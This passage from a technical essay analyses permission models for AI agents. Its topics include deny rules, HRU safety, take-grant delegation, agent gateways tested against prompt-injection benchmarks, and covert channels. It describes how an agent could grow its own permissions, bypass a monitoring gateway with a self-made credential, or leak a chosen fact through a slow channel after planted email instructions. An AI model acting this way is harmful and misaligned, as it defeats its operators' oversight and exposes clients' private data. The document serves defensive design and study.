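| Grants and overriding deny rules | 7 | list, read, draft, delete | send, set forwarding |
| Negated conditions | 8 | list, read, draft, delete | send, set forwarding |

The monthly report program now gets only one surplus operation instead of five, although that one is forwarding. The agent that reads and drafts mail is no better confined, because it can still delete mail under every kind of rule.

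### Operations that every permission treats alike

No combination of these permissions can separate drafting from deletion, because mail.modify and mail.full cover both and mail.read covers neither. Let s(o) be the set of permissions that cover an operation o. If a rule looks only at which permissions cover an operation, its decision is some function f of s(o). Therefore

if s(o) = s(o′), then f(s(o)) = f(s(o′)),

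and the rule must allow both operations or neither. If the operations have k different values of s, no such rules can express more than 2ᵏ sets. The mail service has three values, one for each pair of operations, so the limit is 2³ = 8. Negated conditions reach it because an operator can write a rule for each value, naming the permissions that cover the operation and those that don't. The service is invented, so these counts only illustrate the limit.

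*Expressiveness and Convertibility of Rule-Based Access Control Policies* (Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer, 2026) describes each request by which of the system's conditions are true and which are false. With n conditions there are 2ⁿ possible combinations. Rules that can negate conditions can express any set of these combinations, but two requests with the same combination always get the same decision.

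To help the firm, the platform has to add a permission that treats drafting and deletion differently. A permission for deletion alone would be enough if the service accepts deny rules. The firm could then grant mail.modify and deny the new mail.delete, which leaves {list, read, draft}. With grants only, mail.delete would be useless to the firm, because granting it can't remove deletion from mail.modify. Finer permissions for dangerous operations are therefore much more useful on a platform with deny rules.

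Negation can also reduce the number of permissions a platform needs. The service would need a separate permission for each of its six operations to express all 64 sets with grants alone. With negation, three overlapping permissions would be enough if each operation fell under a different combination of them. But one of those permissions might cover listing, drafting and sending, a grouping that would make little sense to a person approving it.

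Adding more named permissions doesn't always distinguish more kinds of access. In 5,879 of the 8,952 pairs of Google scopes that Xu compared, both scopes allow exactly the same methods, though they may still differ in whose data they reach.

### Why negated conditions can do more than deny rules

In simple cases, negated conditions and deny rules do the same job. Iyer, Masoumzadeh and Narendran (2022), in *On the Expressive Power of Negated Conditions and Negative Authorizations*, give the example of a portal that employees may use unless they are on leave. A single rule could allow employees who are not on leave, or one rule could allow all employees and another could deny people on leave.

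Iyer and colleagues then prove that negated conditions are strictly more expressive. Their proof uses a policy with three conditions, C₁, C₂ and C₃, which allows a request when exactly one of them is true or when all three are. Four rules with negated conditions can express it, one for each allowed combination. Suppose an operator tries to express it with deny rules instead, on a system that refuses by default and lets denials override grants:

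1. A request that meets only C₁ must go through, so some allow rule has to apply to it. Without negation, that rule can require only C₁.
2. The system must refuse a request that meets C₁ and C₂. The same allow rule applies to this request, so a deny rule has to override it. That deny rule can require only C₁, C₂ or both.
3. A request that meets all three conditions must go through, but the deny rule applies to it too and blocks it.

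Changing the defaults doesn't help. If grants override denials, nothing can cancel the allow rule in the second step. If the system allows requests by default, it needs a deny rule to refuse a request that meets none of the conditions, but every deny rule requires at least one condition to be true.

Negated conditions can always replace deny rules. On a system that refuses by default, the operator adds the opposite of each deny rule to every allow rule, but the resulting policy can be much longer. In one of Iyer and colleagues' examples, two deny rules with two conditions each become four allow rules. By the same expansion, ten such deny rules with no conditions in common would become 1,024 allow rules.

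The proof assumes that the order of the rules doesn't matter. Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer (2021), in *Towards a Theory for Semantics and Expressiveness Analysis of Rule-Based Access Control*, showed that deny rules become as expressive as negated conditions if the system reads the rules in order and follows the first that applies. For the policy with three conditions, the list would first allow requests that meet all three, then deny those that meet any two, and finally allow those that meet any one. On the mail service, the list "allow mail.read, deny mail.modify, allow mail.full" produces the eighth set.

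Without such an order, deny rules that override grants can express exactly the policies that Masoumzadeh and colleagues call convex. If a convex policy allows a request that meets certain conditions, and another that meets those conditions and several extra ones, it must also allow every request that meets the first set of conditions and only some of the extra ones.

Realistic policies can break this rule. In Masoumzadeh and colleagues' university example, students may see all coursework for courses they are taking, but only unrestricted coursework for courses they took before. A former student who enrolls in a course again therefore gains access to its restricted coursework. A deny rule for former students and restricted coursework would wrongly block this student.

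The university could avoid the problem by defining "unrestricted" as its own condition, so that no rule would need a negation. The limits of deny rules therefore depend partly on which conditions the platform's engineers define. Masoumzadeh and colleagues warn that richer rules complicate policies and make administrators more likely to misconfigure them.

### Comparing models whose permissions change

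These results compare policies at a single moment, but administrators add and remove rights over time. *A Theory for Comparing the Expressive Power of Access Control Models* (Tripunitara and Li, 2007) treats each model as a system that moves between states. A model defines the possible states, the rules for moving between them, the questions one can ask about a state (such as whether a certain user can read a certain file), and how to answer those questions.

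To show that a second model is at least as expressive as a first, Tripunitara and Li translate the first model's states, rules for change and questions into the second. They define two standards for the translation:

- A *reduction* takes one question at a time. For each state that either system can reach, the other must be able to reach a state that gives the same answer to that question. Different questions may need different states.
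- A *state-matching reduction* requires one state that gives the same answers to all the questions at once.

A reduction preserves the answers to questions such as "could the agent ever send mail?" and "can the agent always read mail?". A state-matching reduction also preserves the answers to questions about combinations of permissions. Suppose one mail service lets an agent switch between permission to read and permission to send, but never hold both. Another lets it switch between holding both and holding neither. In each service the agent can gain and lose either permission, so a reduction exists between them. But only the second service lets the agent read and send at the same time, which is the combination that would concern an operator worried about leaks. No state-matching reduction therefore exists between the two services if each question translates to itself.

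Tripunitara and Li applied the stricter standard to several well-known models, including HRU, in which commands edit an access matrix. HRU can simulate any computer, but it can't match a simple trust-management language in which people define roles and name their members. Adding the first member to an empty role can change any number of answers in one step. An HRU command changes a limited number of cells, so HRU has to pass through states that the simpler language never reaches. The simpler language can't match HRU either. A program can efficiently decide whether someone could ever gain a given right in the simpler language, but no program can decide this in general for HRU, so there is no state-matching reduction from HRU to the simpler language.

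Tripunitara and Li also examined role-based access control, in which users receive permissions through roles such as "bookkeeper". Earlier researchers had argued that it was more expressive than models in which a file's owner controls access. Tripunitara and Li tested this by comparing ARBAC97, a published set of rules for changing roles, with a simple model in which each file has one owner, who can transfer ownership in one step. Each step in ARBAC97 can add rights or remove them, but not both, so during a transfer the file must briefly have two owners or none. For this reason, there is no state-matching reduction from the simple model to ARBAC97, although there is a reduction. Some other set of rules for changing roles might still match the simple model, which they leave as an open problem.

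They also found, in a result similar to the one about negated conditions, that a matrix model gains expressive power when its commands can test for the absence of a right. However, in their comparison, only users of the richer model could also ask whether a right was absent. They leave open whether the result holds when users of both models can ask this.

Iyer and colleagues used state-matching reductions too, so their result covers systems in which administrators add and delete rules.

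### Why "can implement" is too weak a test

Some earlier researchers compared access control models only by whether programmers could use one to implement another. Tripunitara and Li show that this test hardly distinguishes models, because a program could ignore the first model and do all the work itself. Limiting the program's memory prevents this workaround but not others. Tripunitara and Li describe a short program that uses a fixed amount of memory and reproduces role-based access control on one of the simplest matrix models. When an administrator adds a user to a role, the program searches the matrix and copies rights until none are left to copy.

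Other researchers had already used role-based access control to implement a model whose safety question is undecidable. Together, the two constructions would make the simplest matrix model as expressive as that model, even though a program can easily decide safety for the simplest one.

The accounting firm's monitor is also a program that implements one permission model on top of another. It can enforce "read and draft, never delete or send" on a service whose only permission allows everything. This shows that the firm can write a good monitor, but the service's permissions still can't express the rule, and the token the monitor uses is as broad as before.

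Greater expressive power doesn't necessarily make a platform a better choice, either. *Decomposing, Comparing, and Synthesizing Access Control Expressiveness Simulations* (Garrison and Lee, 2015) advises an organization to write down its requirements and then check which systems can meet them. For the firm's drafting agent, a mail service that expresses 8 sets is no better than one that expresses 4, and a service that offered only {read, draft} would be better than both.

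### Whether any list of scopes can capture a task

Sharma and colleagues claim that no refinement of scopes can close the gap between what a user asks for and what a scope allows. They cite the many combinations of arguments, the values that become known only during a task, and the amounts that vary over a continuous range.

The problem with combinations is mainly the number of scopes they require. A bank that offered a scope for each possible payment to 200 recipients, in any amount from one cent to $1,000, would need 200 × 100,000 = 20 million scopes. Separate scopes for recipients and amounts would not solve this, because OAuth scopes only add access. An agent with the scopes "pay Bob" and "pay $100" could pay Bob any amount and pay anyone $100.

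Sharma and colleagues mention a scope such as `transfer_up_to_500` as the obvious refinement. A cap like this also allows every smaller amount, but deny rules could block those. An operator could grant payments of up to $100 and deny payments of up to $99.99, which leaves only payments of exactly $100. The bank would still have to define a scope for each cap, which would be extremely cumbersome, but the list would be finite because money comes in whole cents.

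Finer scopes can't reduce excess permission when the right scope depends on a value computed during the task, because the operator doesn't yet know which scope to choose. When a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account, Chase doesn't know the amount in advance. If the balance could be anything up to $10,000, a grant that is sure to be sufficient has to allow every payment up to $2,500. Counted in cents, that grant covers 250,000 different amounts, although the task needs only one.

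Sharma and colleagues are therefore right about scopes that someone chooses before the task begins, but their argument is weaker against rules that refer to a value without stating it.

### Conditions checked at the time of the call

Cloud providers already let operators attach conditions to permissions, such as AWS's limits on region or time. The operator writes the condition in advance, and the platform evaluates it when a call arrives. Masoumzadeh and colleagues give the example of a condition that tests whether the requester owns the folder containing a file. Whoever writes that rule doesn't need to know who will own which folders later.

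Conditions also avoid the 20 million scopes. If the platform lets conditions refer to both the recipient and the amount, a rule can require that the recipient is Bob and that the amount is $100, so the operator needs only two comparisons.

Some computed values fit into conditions as well. Suppose the user keeps savings at Chase and asks an agent to pay Bob a quarter of them. Chase could enforce

amount = savings balance / 4

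without knowing the balance when the user approves the rule. The bank would have to make the balance available to its policy language, and the language would have to support division. No fixed scope could do this, but a condition could.

The original task is harder because the balance is at Citi, so Chase needs evidence of it, such as PAuth's signed values. Conditions alone can't replace that evidence, but a policy language that could verify the signatures might use it.

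A condition meant to authorize a single payment also needs a record of earlier calls. With $400 in savings, the rule above allows a $100 payment. If that payment comes out of the savings, $300 remains, and the rule then allows another of $75. An agent could keep paying Bob a quarter of what was left. The bank would have to cancel the permission after its first use or calculate every payment from the original balance.

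Sharma and colleagues distinguish standing limits, including policies written in languages such as Cedar, from the authorization of a task. The distinction is useful, but it depends on when someone writes the policy, not on what the language can express. For example, a session policy for temporary AWS credentials could include conditions that set the limits for a single task.

Someone still has to turn the task into conditions. PAuth automates a similar step, but Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt may cause it to authorize more than the user intended. They also divide least privilege into several levels, including which tools an agent can see, whether the current step requires a tool, which arguments the agent may use, and how much data the tool returns. Finer scopes mostly narrow the choice of tools. Conditions can restrict arguments, but a condition that only allows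 or refuses a call can't remove a client's income from the message the call returns.

Conditions are limited in the same way as permissions, except that they distinguish calls rather than operations. If every condition the platform evaluates has the same result for two calls, no policy can allow one and refuse the other. If a mail service let conditions refer to the operation's name, a policy could allow drafting and refuse deletion. If the service also exposed the recipient's address, the firm could restrict the monthly report to one client. But if it exposed nothing about a message's text, no policy could allow a harmless draft to Ben and refuse a draft to him that reveals Ada's income.

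## Whether a grant can grow after it is made

Every restriction so far depends on the agent's permissions staying the same. But platforms have operations that change permissions, such as sharing a mailbox or issuing a new credential. If the accounting firm withholds permission to send mail but the agent can use one of these operations, the agent may be able to get that permission later.

### The safety question

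Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, gave this problem its standard form. Their model, HRU, combines an access matrix with a list of commands that can change it. Each command tests whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it carries out a fixed series of basic operations, which can enter or delete a right and create or destroy a subject (a user or program that can hold rights) or an object. One command lets a file's owner give someone else the right to read it:

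```
command CONFER_read(owner, friend, file)
    if own in (owner, file)
    then enter read into (friend, file)
end
```

The safety question asks whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that didn't contain it before. If none could, the starting matrix is safe for that right. (The question is unrelated to safety properties.)

Almost any useful system is unsafe by this definition, since an owner can always let a friend read a file. Harrison and colleagues therefore advised removing trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether a system is safe. The accounting firm would remove its administrator, who can always give the agent more permissions, and check whether the agent could still gain the right to send.

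Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, point out that the answer can depend on what "before" means. Under the 1976 definition, a right is new if the cell lacked it immediately before the operation, so deleting a right and then restoring it counts as a leak. They find it more natural to ask whether a cell could gain a right that it lacked at the start. The question can cover every cell, one object, or one subject and one object. The firm's question, whether this agent could ever send from this mailbox, is of the last kind.

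### An access matrix that works as a computer

No procedure can answer the safety question for every HRU system. Harrison and colleagues proved this by showing that HRU commands can imitate any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The current state and the symbol under the head determine what the machine writes in that cell, which state it enters next, and whether the head moves left or right.

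In the matrix, each tape cell that the head has visited has its own subject. Each subject owns the next, which records the order of the cells. A subject has a right named X over itself when its cell holds the symbol X, and a right named q over itself when the head is at that cell and the machine is in state q. The last subject also has a right named "end".

Suppose the tape reads WXYZ, the head is on the second cell, and the machine is in state q. In this state, reading X makes the machine write Y, enter state p and move left. One HRU command can simulate this step. It checks that subject 1 owns subject 2 and that subject 2 has the rights q and X over itself. It then deletes those two rights, gives subject 2 the right Y over itself, and gives subject 1 the right p over itself.

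| Subject | Rights over itself before | Rights over itself after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | W, p |
| 2 | X, q | Y |
| 3 | Y | Y |
| 4 | Z, end | Z, end |

If the head moves past the last subject, another command creates a new subject. At most one command can apply at any time, so the matrix reproduces the machine's steps exactly.

A subject gains the right named after the machine's final state only if the machine reaches that state. A procedure that could answer the safety question for every system could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine halts, which Turing proved impossible. Tripunitara and Li show that the narrower question about one subject and one object is also undecidable.

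This result rules out a procedure that works for every system, but a particular system can be easy to check. In one of Tripunitara and Li's examples, Alice owns a file that nobody has the right to read. The only command that grants this right requires the giver to have it already, so nobody can ever obtain it, however many users and files the other commands create. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to checking grammars for ambiguity. No method can determine for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but people can still design a grammar for a programming language and prove that it isn't.

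Harrison and colleagues also explain that for some individual systems, no procedure can correctly decide whether each starting matrix is safe. This is because an HRU system can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine. A program that tries longer and longer sequences of commands will eventually find the leak if a matrix is unsafe, but it may run forever if the matrix is safe.

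Real platforms can hold only a limited number of objects, so whether a grant can grow is decidable in principle. But the problem is PSPACE-complete even when no command can create anything, so checking can still be impractical.

### Restrictions that make the question decidable

The difficulty comes from HRU's rules for changing the access matrix. Tripunitara and Li contrast HRU with Graham and Denning's scheme, which also uses an access matrix but allows only specific kinds of transfer. A program can decide safety for that scheme in polynomial time.

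In HRU, whether a right can leak is decidable if each command performs only one basic operation. Such a command can't both create a subject and give it rights, so creating many subjects can't leak a right that creating one couldn't. This limits the length of the shortest sequence of commands that leaks a right, and a program can try every sequence up to that limit.

Harrison and colleagues' proof of this result also assumed that deletions never help cause a leak. Tripunitara and Li found that this was wrong, because deleting a right can let a later command leak it again. They corrected the proof. The result has little practical use, however, because ordinary systems need longer commands. Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.

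Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* reviews other restrictions. Banning all deletion makes the question decidable if each command tests for only one right, but not if commands can test for two. The question is also decidable for a class of systems in which a new subject never has more rights than its creator and two different types of subject can't create each other, directly or through their descendants. An operator could apply both rules to agents that create other agents.

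### Acquiring a right through an intermediary

The take-grant model fixes the rules for changing rights in advance. It represents a system as a graph in which arrows show who has which rights over what. Subjects can act, while objects can only hold rights. The model has four rules:

- Take: a subject with the "take" right over something can copy any right that it holds.
- Grant: a subject with the "grant" right over something can give it any right that the subject holds.
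- Create: a subject can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can give up its own rights.

Suppose the accounting firm's agent can take credentials from a vault. A nightly script can put credentials into the vault and can also send mail:

`agent —take→ vault ←grant— script —send→ mailbox`

The agent starts with no rights over the mailbox or the script, but it can acquire the right to send in two steps:

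1. The script grants the vault its right to send from the mailbox.
2. The agent takes that right from the vault.

Both steps follow the rules. An administrator who reviewed only the agent's permissions beforehand would have seen access to a vault that contained no mail credential.

The first step requires the script to act. Bishop distinguishes this kind of sharing from theft, in which the thief obtains a right that no original holder grants to anyone. The agent can't steal the right to send, because it would need the "take" right over the script, and nobody holds that right to pass on. If the firm added a maintenance program that could take from the script and grant to the agent, that program could grant the agent its "take" right over the script. The agent could then take the right to send without the script acting.

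If two subjects cooperate, rights can pass in either direction between them, whichever way the arrow points. Suppose the script has the right to send, and the only arrow between it and the agent lets the script take rights from the agent. The agent creates an object over which it has the "take" and "grant" rights. The script takes the "grant" right over this object from the agent and uses it to give the object the right to send. The agent then takes that right from the object.

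A program can test for either sharing or theft by looking for certain paths through the graph. This takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects can create unlimited new objects. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gave an early result of this kind. But the model is too crude for many policies. A subject that can grant any one of its rights to the vault can grant all of them, so the firm can't let the script share permission to read mail without also letting it share permission to send it.

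### Delegating to an outside organization

Li, Mitchell and Winsborough (2005), in *Beyond Proof-of-compliance*, studied the safety question for trust management, in which organizations let one another decide who gets access. Suppose the accounting firm lets a payroll contractor's staff read some of its mail:

Firm.read ← Contractor.staff

The contractor can add anyone to its staff list, so an outsider could gain access without any change to the firm's own rules. The firm could prevent this by also requiring its own approval:

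Firm.read ← Contractor.staff ∩ Firm.approved

Li and colleagues let an organization specify which lists can't grow and which can't shrink. If the firm's approved list can't grow, nobody outside it can ever read the mail, whatever the contractor does. A program can check this guarantee in polynomial time. Adding a statement in these languages never removes anyone from a list, so the program only has to consider the worst case, in which every list that can grow contains everyone.

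Similar methods can quickly determine whether a trusted user will always keep access, or whether anyone could ever hold two given permissions together. It takes longer to determine whether, for example, everyone who can ever read a file will also be an employee. This problem is decidable in all four languages that Li and colleagues studied, and solvable in polynomial time for the simplest. It is PSPACE-complete for a language that can also refer to lists kept by every member of another list, such as the staff of any approved partner.

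### Permissions that confer permissions

An agent on someone else's platform can change its own permissions only through operations that the platform exposes, so the operator needs to know which permissions include those operations. Suppose the example mail service adds a permission called grants.manage, which covers a single operation that gives an app any permission on the list. This permission has the smallest footprint of any the service offers, yet an agent that holds only grants.manage can give itself mail.full and then use all six mail operations.

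The firm can account for this by calculating how far a grant could grow. Let F₀ be the original grant, and let G(F) be the set of permissions that an agent holding F could give itself. The firm repeatedly calculates

Fᵢ₊₁ = Fᵢ ∪ G(Fᵢ)

until nothing changes. This must happen eventually, because the platform has a finite list of permissions and the calculation never removes one. The firm should then judge the grant by the final footprint. For grants.manage, the footprint grows from one operation to seven. If the agent can also create credentials for other apps, the calculation has to include those apps' permissions.

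The footprints in Xu's study don't include this growth. Application.ReadWrite.All appeared narrower by number of endpoints than AppRegistration.Create and Directory.Read.All combined. But the security company Tenable's *Dangerous Application Permissions Affecting the Tenant* warns that an attacker with Application.ReadWrite.All can add credentials to more privileged applications and impersonate them, potentially gaining the powers of a Global Administrator. AppRegistration.Create only lets an app create new registrations, and is intended to reduce overuse of Application.ReadWrite.All, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026).

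Counting endpoints is just as misleading for DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All, which gives access to few endpoints but lets an app create permission grants. Tenable also warns that an attacker can use AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All to obtain another permission that lets them manage directory roles.

Operators can't easily limit such a permission after granting it. In *Restrict Microsoft Graph API permission*, a 2024 discussion on Microsoft's support site, Vasil Michev knew of no way to restrict AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All and suggested using a custom role limited to one application instead. Another participant warned that adding a custom role alongside the broad permission wouldn't restrict it.

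Microsoft now blocks some of the most dangerous permissions, including Application.ReadWrite.All, for agents registered under its agent identities. An operator that runs its agent as an ordinary app has to withhold those permissions itself.

An agent that can't increase its own permissions may still be able to increase another's. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) uses the term "gatekeeping" for an agent that can't access sensitive data itself but can approve someone else's access. At the accounting firm, a hostile message might persuade such an agent to let another agent read client mail. A calculation that covered only the first agent's grant would leave out that access.

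Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence one another. One agent may influence a second if it can write something the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly. Parisel treats direct communication as two-way because even a reply to a request can carry hostile instructions. An organization sets a threshold to exclude minor links, then counts the actions of every agent within reach as part of the first agent's exposure. This deliberately overestimates the danger, since an agent that can influence another doesn't necessarily control it.

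### Narrowing authority at each delegation

When an agent hands work to another, Tran-Truong and colleagues' rule requires the new grant to fit inside the previous one. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, adds a list of actions that agents may not combine. A scope S = (R, A, D, X) contains the permitted resources R, types of action A and classes of data D, along with the forbidden pairs of action types X. Two scopes combine as follows:

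S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

Suppose a coordinating agent may read, draft and send, but may not both read and send in one session. It delegates to a second agent whose role allows those three actions and deleting, but forbids combining drafting with sending. The second agent may read, draft and send, but not delete, and both bans on combinations apply to it. A gateway outside the language model calculates this new scope and keeps one record of actions for the whole session, so the coordinator can't avoid its ban by reading a message itself and asking the second agent to send it.

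Muruaga proves two results about this scheme. The first is that the set of resources an agent can reach within a damage budget never grows from one agent to the next in the chain, provided that each agent inherits a record of how much of the budget earlier agents have used. Each resource uses an assigned amount of the budget. An attacker who takes over an agent far down the chain can reach no more than that agent could. The set doesn't have to shrink, however, so every agent in a chain could have the same broad scope as the first.

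The second result covers harmful outcomes that require a combination of actions, such as reading a secret and then sending it. Suppose every such outcome requires at least one pair in X, the gateway checks actions one at a time, and X stays fixed during the session. Then no permitted sequence of actions can produce one, because the gateway refuses the second action in the pair.

This guarantee depends on whoever writes the list of banned pairs. On InjecAgent, a complete list blocked all 544 data-theft attacks, but 39.9% succeeded after Muruaga removed one pair. The user's declared intent can also cancel specific bans before a session starts. An agent that answers the firm's clients has to both read and send, so the firm would have to cancel the ban on combining the two. The theorem would then no longer guarantee that the agent can't send one client's data to another.

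Muruaga also tested the scheme on AgentDojo by inserting an attacker's call after the first legitimate one, as if the attacker controlled the model. The scheme stopped every attack that sent data or money out. Without it, those attacks had succeeded in 75–100% of runs, depending on the type of task. Eighteen of the 609 attack runs still succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker's action was the same type as one the user's task needed. For example, the scheme classed creating a calendar event as "write", so it couldn't distinguish an attacker's event from other writing that the task required. The other four succeeded because the list didn't ban combining reading with deletion.

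Broad categories caused a similar problem on ASB, where 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through. These attacks used tools that export data, but the scheme had classed the tools as "write" instead of as sending data outside. Muruaga found that the correct class would have blocked the attacks. But better classes can't stop an attack that needs only one permitted action, and 60.4% of InjecAgent's direct-harm attacks still succeeded. An attacker can also read data in one session and send it in another, because each session starts with an empty record.

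With the protection, the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed under attack fell by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated human approvals, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval.

### Tying each agent to a person

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, start from the permissions that people already have. Their framework adds agents, delegations and sessions to an organization's existing access rules without changing what those rules allow people to do. They prove that an agent can use a permission on a resource only if all of the following hold:

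- Some person has that permission under the original rules.
- An unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent.
- The agent has an active session in a scope that covers the resource.

Suppose a clerk at the accounting firm can read a client's folder and delegates to a planning agent for one hour. The planning agent delegates to a reading agent, which has a session covering the folder. The reading agent can open the folder until the clerk's delegation expires, someone ends the session, or the clerk loses access. After that, the system refuses the next request unless another person and delegation chain satisfy the conditions. Similarly, an employee who isn't allowed to see salaries can't give an agent access to them by asking it to look them up.

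Muruaga's scheme fixes the limits at the start of a session and can only narrow them afterwards. In Ibrahim and Li's framework, an agent can gain access while it works if someone adds a delegation or a session, but only access that some person at the start of a valid chain has.

The framework also doesn't guarantee that authority narrows at each step. Its theorem covers only the session of the agent making the request, not the sessions of the agents that delegated to it. The reading agent could therefore open a folder that the planner couldn't, as long as the clerk could. Ibrahim and Li leave the policy writer to define which scopes are narrower than others.

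Another weakness appears when one agent serves several people. The theorem requires only that some suitable person exists, not that the agent is working for that person at the time. If Ada's accountant and Ben's accountant both delegate to the same agent, it might use the access of Ben's accountant while carrying out a request from Ada's. The firm could avoid this by giving each accountant a separate agent with its own identity.

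Ibrahim and Li tested the framework's speed but not its resistance to attack. With about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took about 7 milliseconds. The added rules made checks take up to 2.2 times as long on average.

Neither framework changes the permissions that the platform enforces. Like any monitor, Muruaga's gateway and Ibrahim and Li's equivalent have to intercept every call. If an agent can create a credential that the mail service accepts directly, it can bypass the gateway, and neither proof covers what the agent does next.

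## Whether limiting leaks limits harm

Even if the accounting firm permanently fixes its agent's permissions and leaves no way around the monitor, the agent still has to answer clients. Its choices about what to send and when can reveal information the firm wanted to keep private. Lampson proposed closing such channels where possible and slowing the rest.

The US Defense Department later set numerical thresholds for covert channel speed. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of its 1985 security criteria (the Orange Book), calls a channel fast if it can carry more than 100 bits per second, about the speed of many computer terminals of the time. It accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most settings, because slowing them further often slows the system for everyone. It also recommends that systems be able to log the use of any channel that might exceed one bit every ten seconds, so that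 administrators can notice a serious leak.

### Measuring a channel in bits

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, the uncertainty about a value X, called its entropy, is

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), taken over all values x.

Let X be the signal that a sender puts into a channel and Y what the receiver observes. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once the receiver has seen Y. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the capacity of a channel as

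C = max [H(X) − H(X | Y)] / E(T),

where E(T) is the average time a signal takes and the maximum is over how often the sender uses each signal. A channel that delivers one of two signals each day, without errors, has a capacity of one bit per day.

Suppose Ada's record at the firm is 400 characters long, or 3,200 bits at 8 bits per character, and her medical expenses show whether she has a given diagnosis. At one bit per day, leaking the whole record would take almost nine years, but leaking whether she has the diagnosis would take one day.

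| Secret | Size in bits | At 100 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 1 bit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Ada has the diagnosis | 1 | 0.01 seconds | 1 second | 1 day |
| An encryption key | 512 | 5 seconds | 9 minutes | 1.4 years |
| Ada's record | 3,200 | 32 seconds | 53 minutes | 8.8 years |
| A language model's weights (1 terabyte) | 8 trillion | 2,500 years | 250,000 years | 22 billion years |

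Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* uses the example of an encryption key to show that the Orange Book's limit of one bit per second offers little reassurance.

Adding noise to a channel lowers its capacity, but the receiver can make up for this by waiting for repeated signals. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, consider a channel that delivers one signal about every 17 minutes and corrupts a quarter of them. If the sender keeps repeating the answer to a yes-or-no question, the receiver can be 99% sure of it after around five hours.

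A channel can have a capacity of zero and still leak a short secret. In an example from Moskowitz and Kang, the first bit takes one unit of time to send, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate, n / (2ⁿ − 1), falls toward zero as n grows. But the first four bits arrive intact after 15 units. Moskowitz and Kang therefore wanted designers to state the channel's capacity and also the length of the message they would tolerate leaking, in what time and with what accuracy.

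### What a limit on bits guarantees

A limit on leaked bits can limit how much a leak helps an attacker guess correctly. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) defines a measure under which a leak of n bits multiplies the chance of a correct guess by at most 2ⁿ. This holds for any fact about the secret, even one the attacker picks after seeing the signal.

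The measure that Issa and colleagues propose can differ greatly from the average used in the capacity formula. An example they take from Geoffrey Smith, scaled to a 512-bit key, compares two channels. The first reveals the whole key in one case out of eight and almost nothing otherwise, while the second always reveals the first 65 bits of the key. On average they leak nearly the same amount, about 64 and 65 bits. But an attacker has at least a one in eight chance of learning the key from the first channel, and only a 1 in 2⁴⁴⁷ chance of guessing it from the second. Their measure gives about 509 bits for the first channel and 65 for the second.

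Even this stricter guarantee limits only the factor by which an attacker's chance of success grows. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a file of random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users, from which one user's password leaks. The leak raises the chance of guessing the whole file from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible, but it raises the chance of guessing some user's password from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. Both chances grow by a factor of 2¹⁰, so the leak is measured as 10 bits in both cases.

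The harm can also depend on what the receiver does with the answer. Alvim and colleagues describe a cancer test that detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 7% of healthy people, in a population where 1 person in 125 has the disease. The test doesn't help someone who only wants to guess correctly as often as possible, because "no cancer" remains the best guess even after a positive result. But a positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8% to about 9%, which could matter a great deal to an insurer.

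### A sender that picks the most damaging fact

Schroeder de Witt argues that capacity limits have seemed safer than they are because people assumed the sender would leak data indiscriminately. If a faulty program leaked one bit a day from Ada's file, the bit would probably be a meaningless fragment of an address or a sum. An agent that understands the file can work out which fact would hurt her most and use the whole channel to leak it.

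The receiver also has to know which question the bit answers. A message naming the question could be much longer than the answer, but Schroeder de Witt points out that the sender may not have to send it. People who can't communicate often choose the same option because it stands out to everyone, which economists call a Schelling point. For example, people might choose a city's main station as a place to meet. If the sender and receiver know the same things about the world, the most damaging question about a medical file may be obvious to both, and only the answer has to pass through the channel.

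A limit on capacity remains true when the sender is strategic in this way. The firm can still say that no more than 30 bits left in a month, but it can no longer conclude that the month's leaks did little damage. That conclusion follows, according to Schroeder de Witt, only if the firm can establish at least one of three things:

- The sender isn't strategic.
- The sender and receiver have too little in common to settle on a harmful question.
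- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact they could settle on.

The condition on capacity is very hard to meet for a fact like Ada's diagnosis. If 1 client in 125 has it, anyone would already guess "no", so its entropy is only about 0.07 bits. If the diagnosis stays sensitive for ten years, the channel must carry less than 0.07 bits in that time, or about one bit every 150 years. Even a channel too small to settle the question could shift the odds, as the cancer test does.

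If the firm's agent reads mail from strangers, the firm can't rely on a lack of common ground either. An attacker can plant instructions in an email that tell the agent which fact to report. The attacker and the agent then need no Schelling point, and the agent need not want to harm anyone. Schroeder de Witt writes mainly about agents that coordinate on their own, but his conclusion applies at least as well to a manipulated agent.

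### Testing the argument

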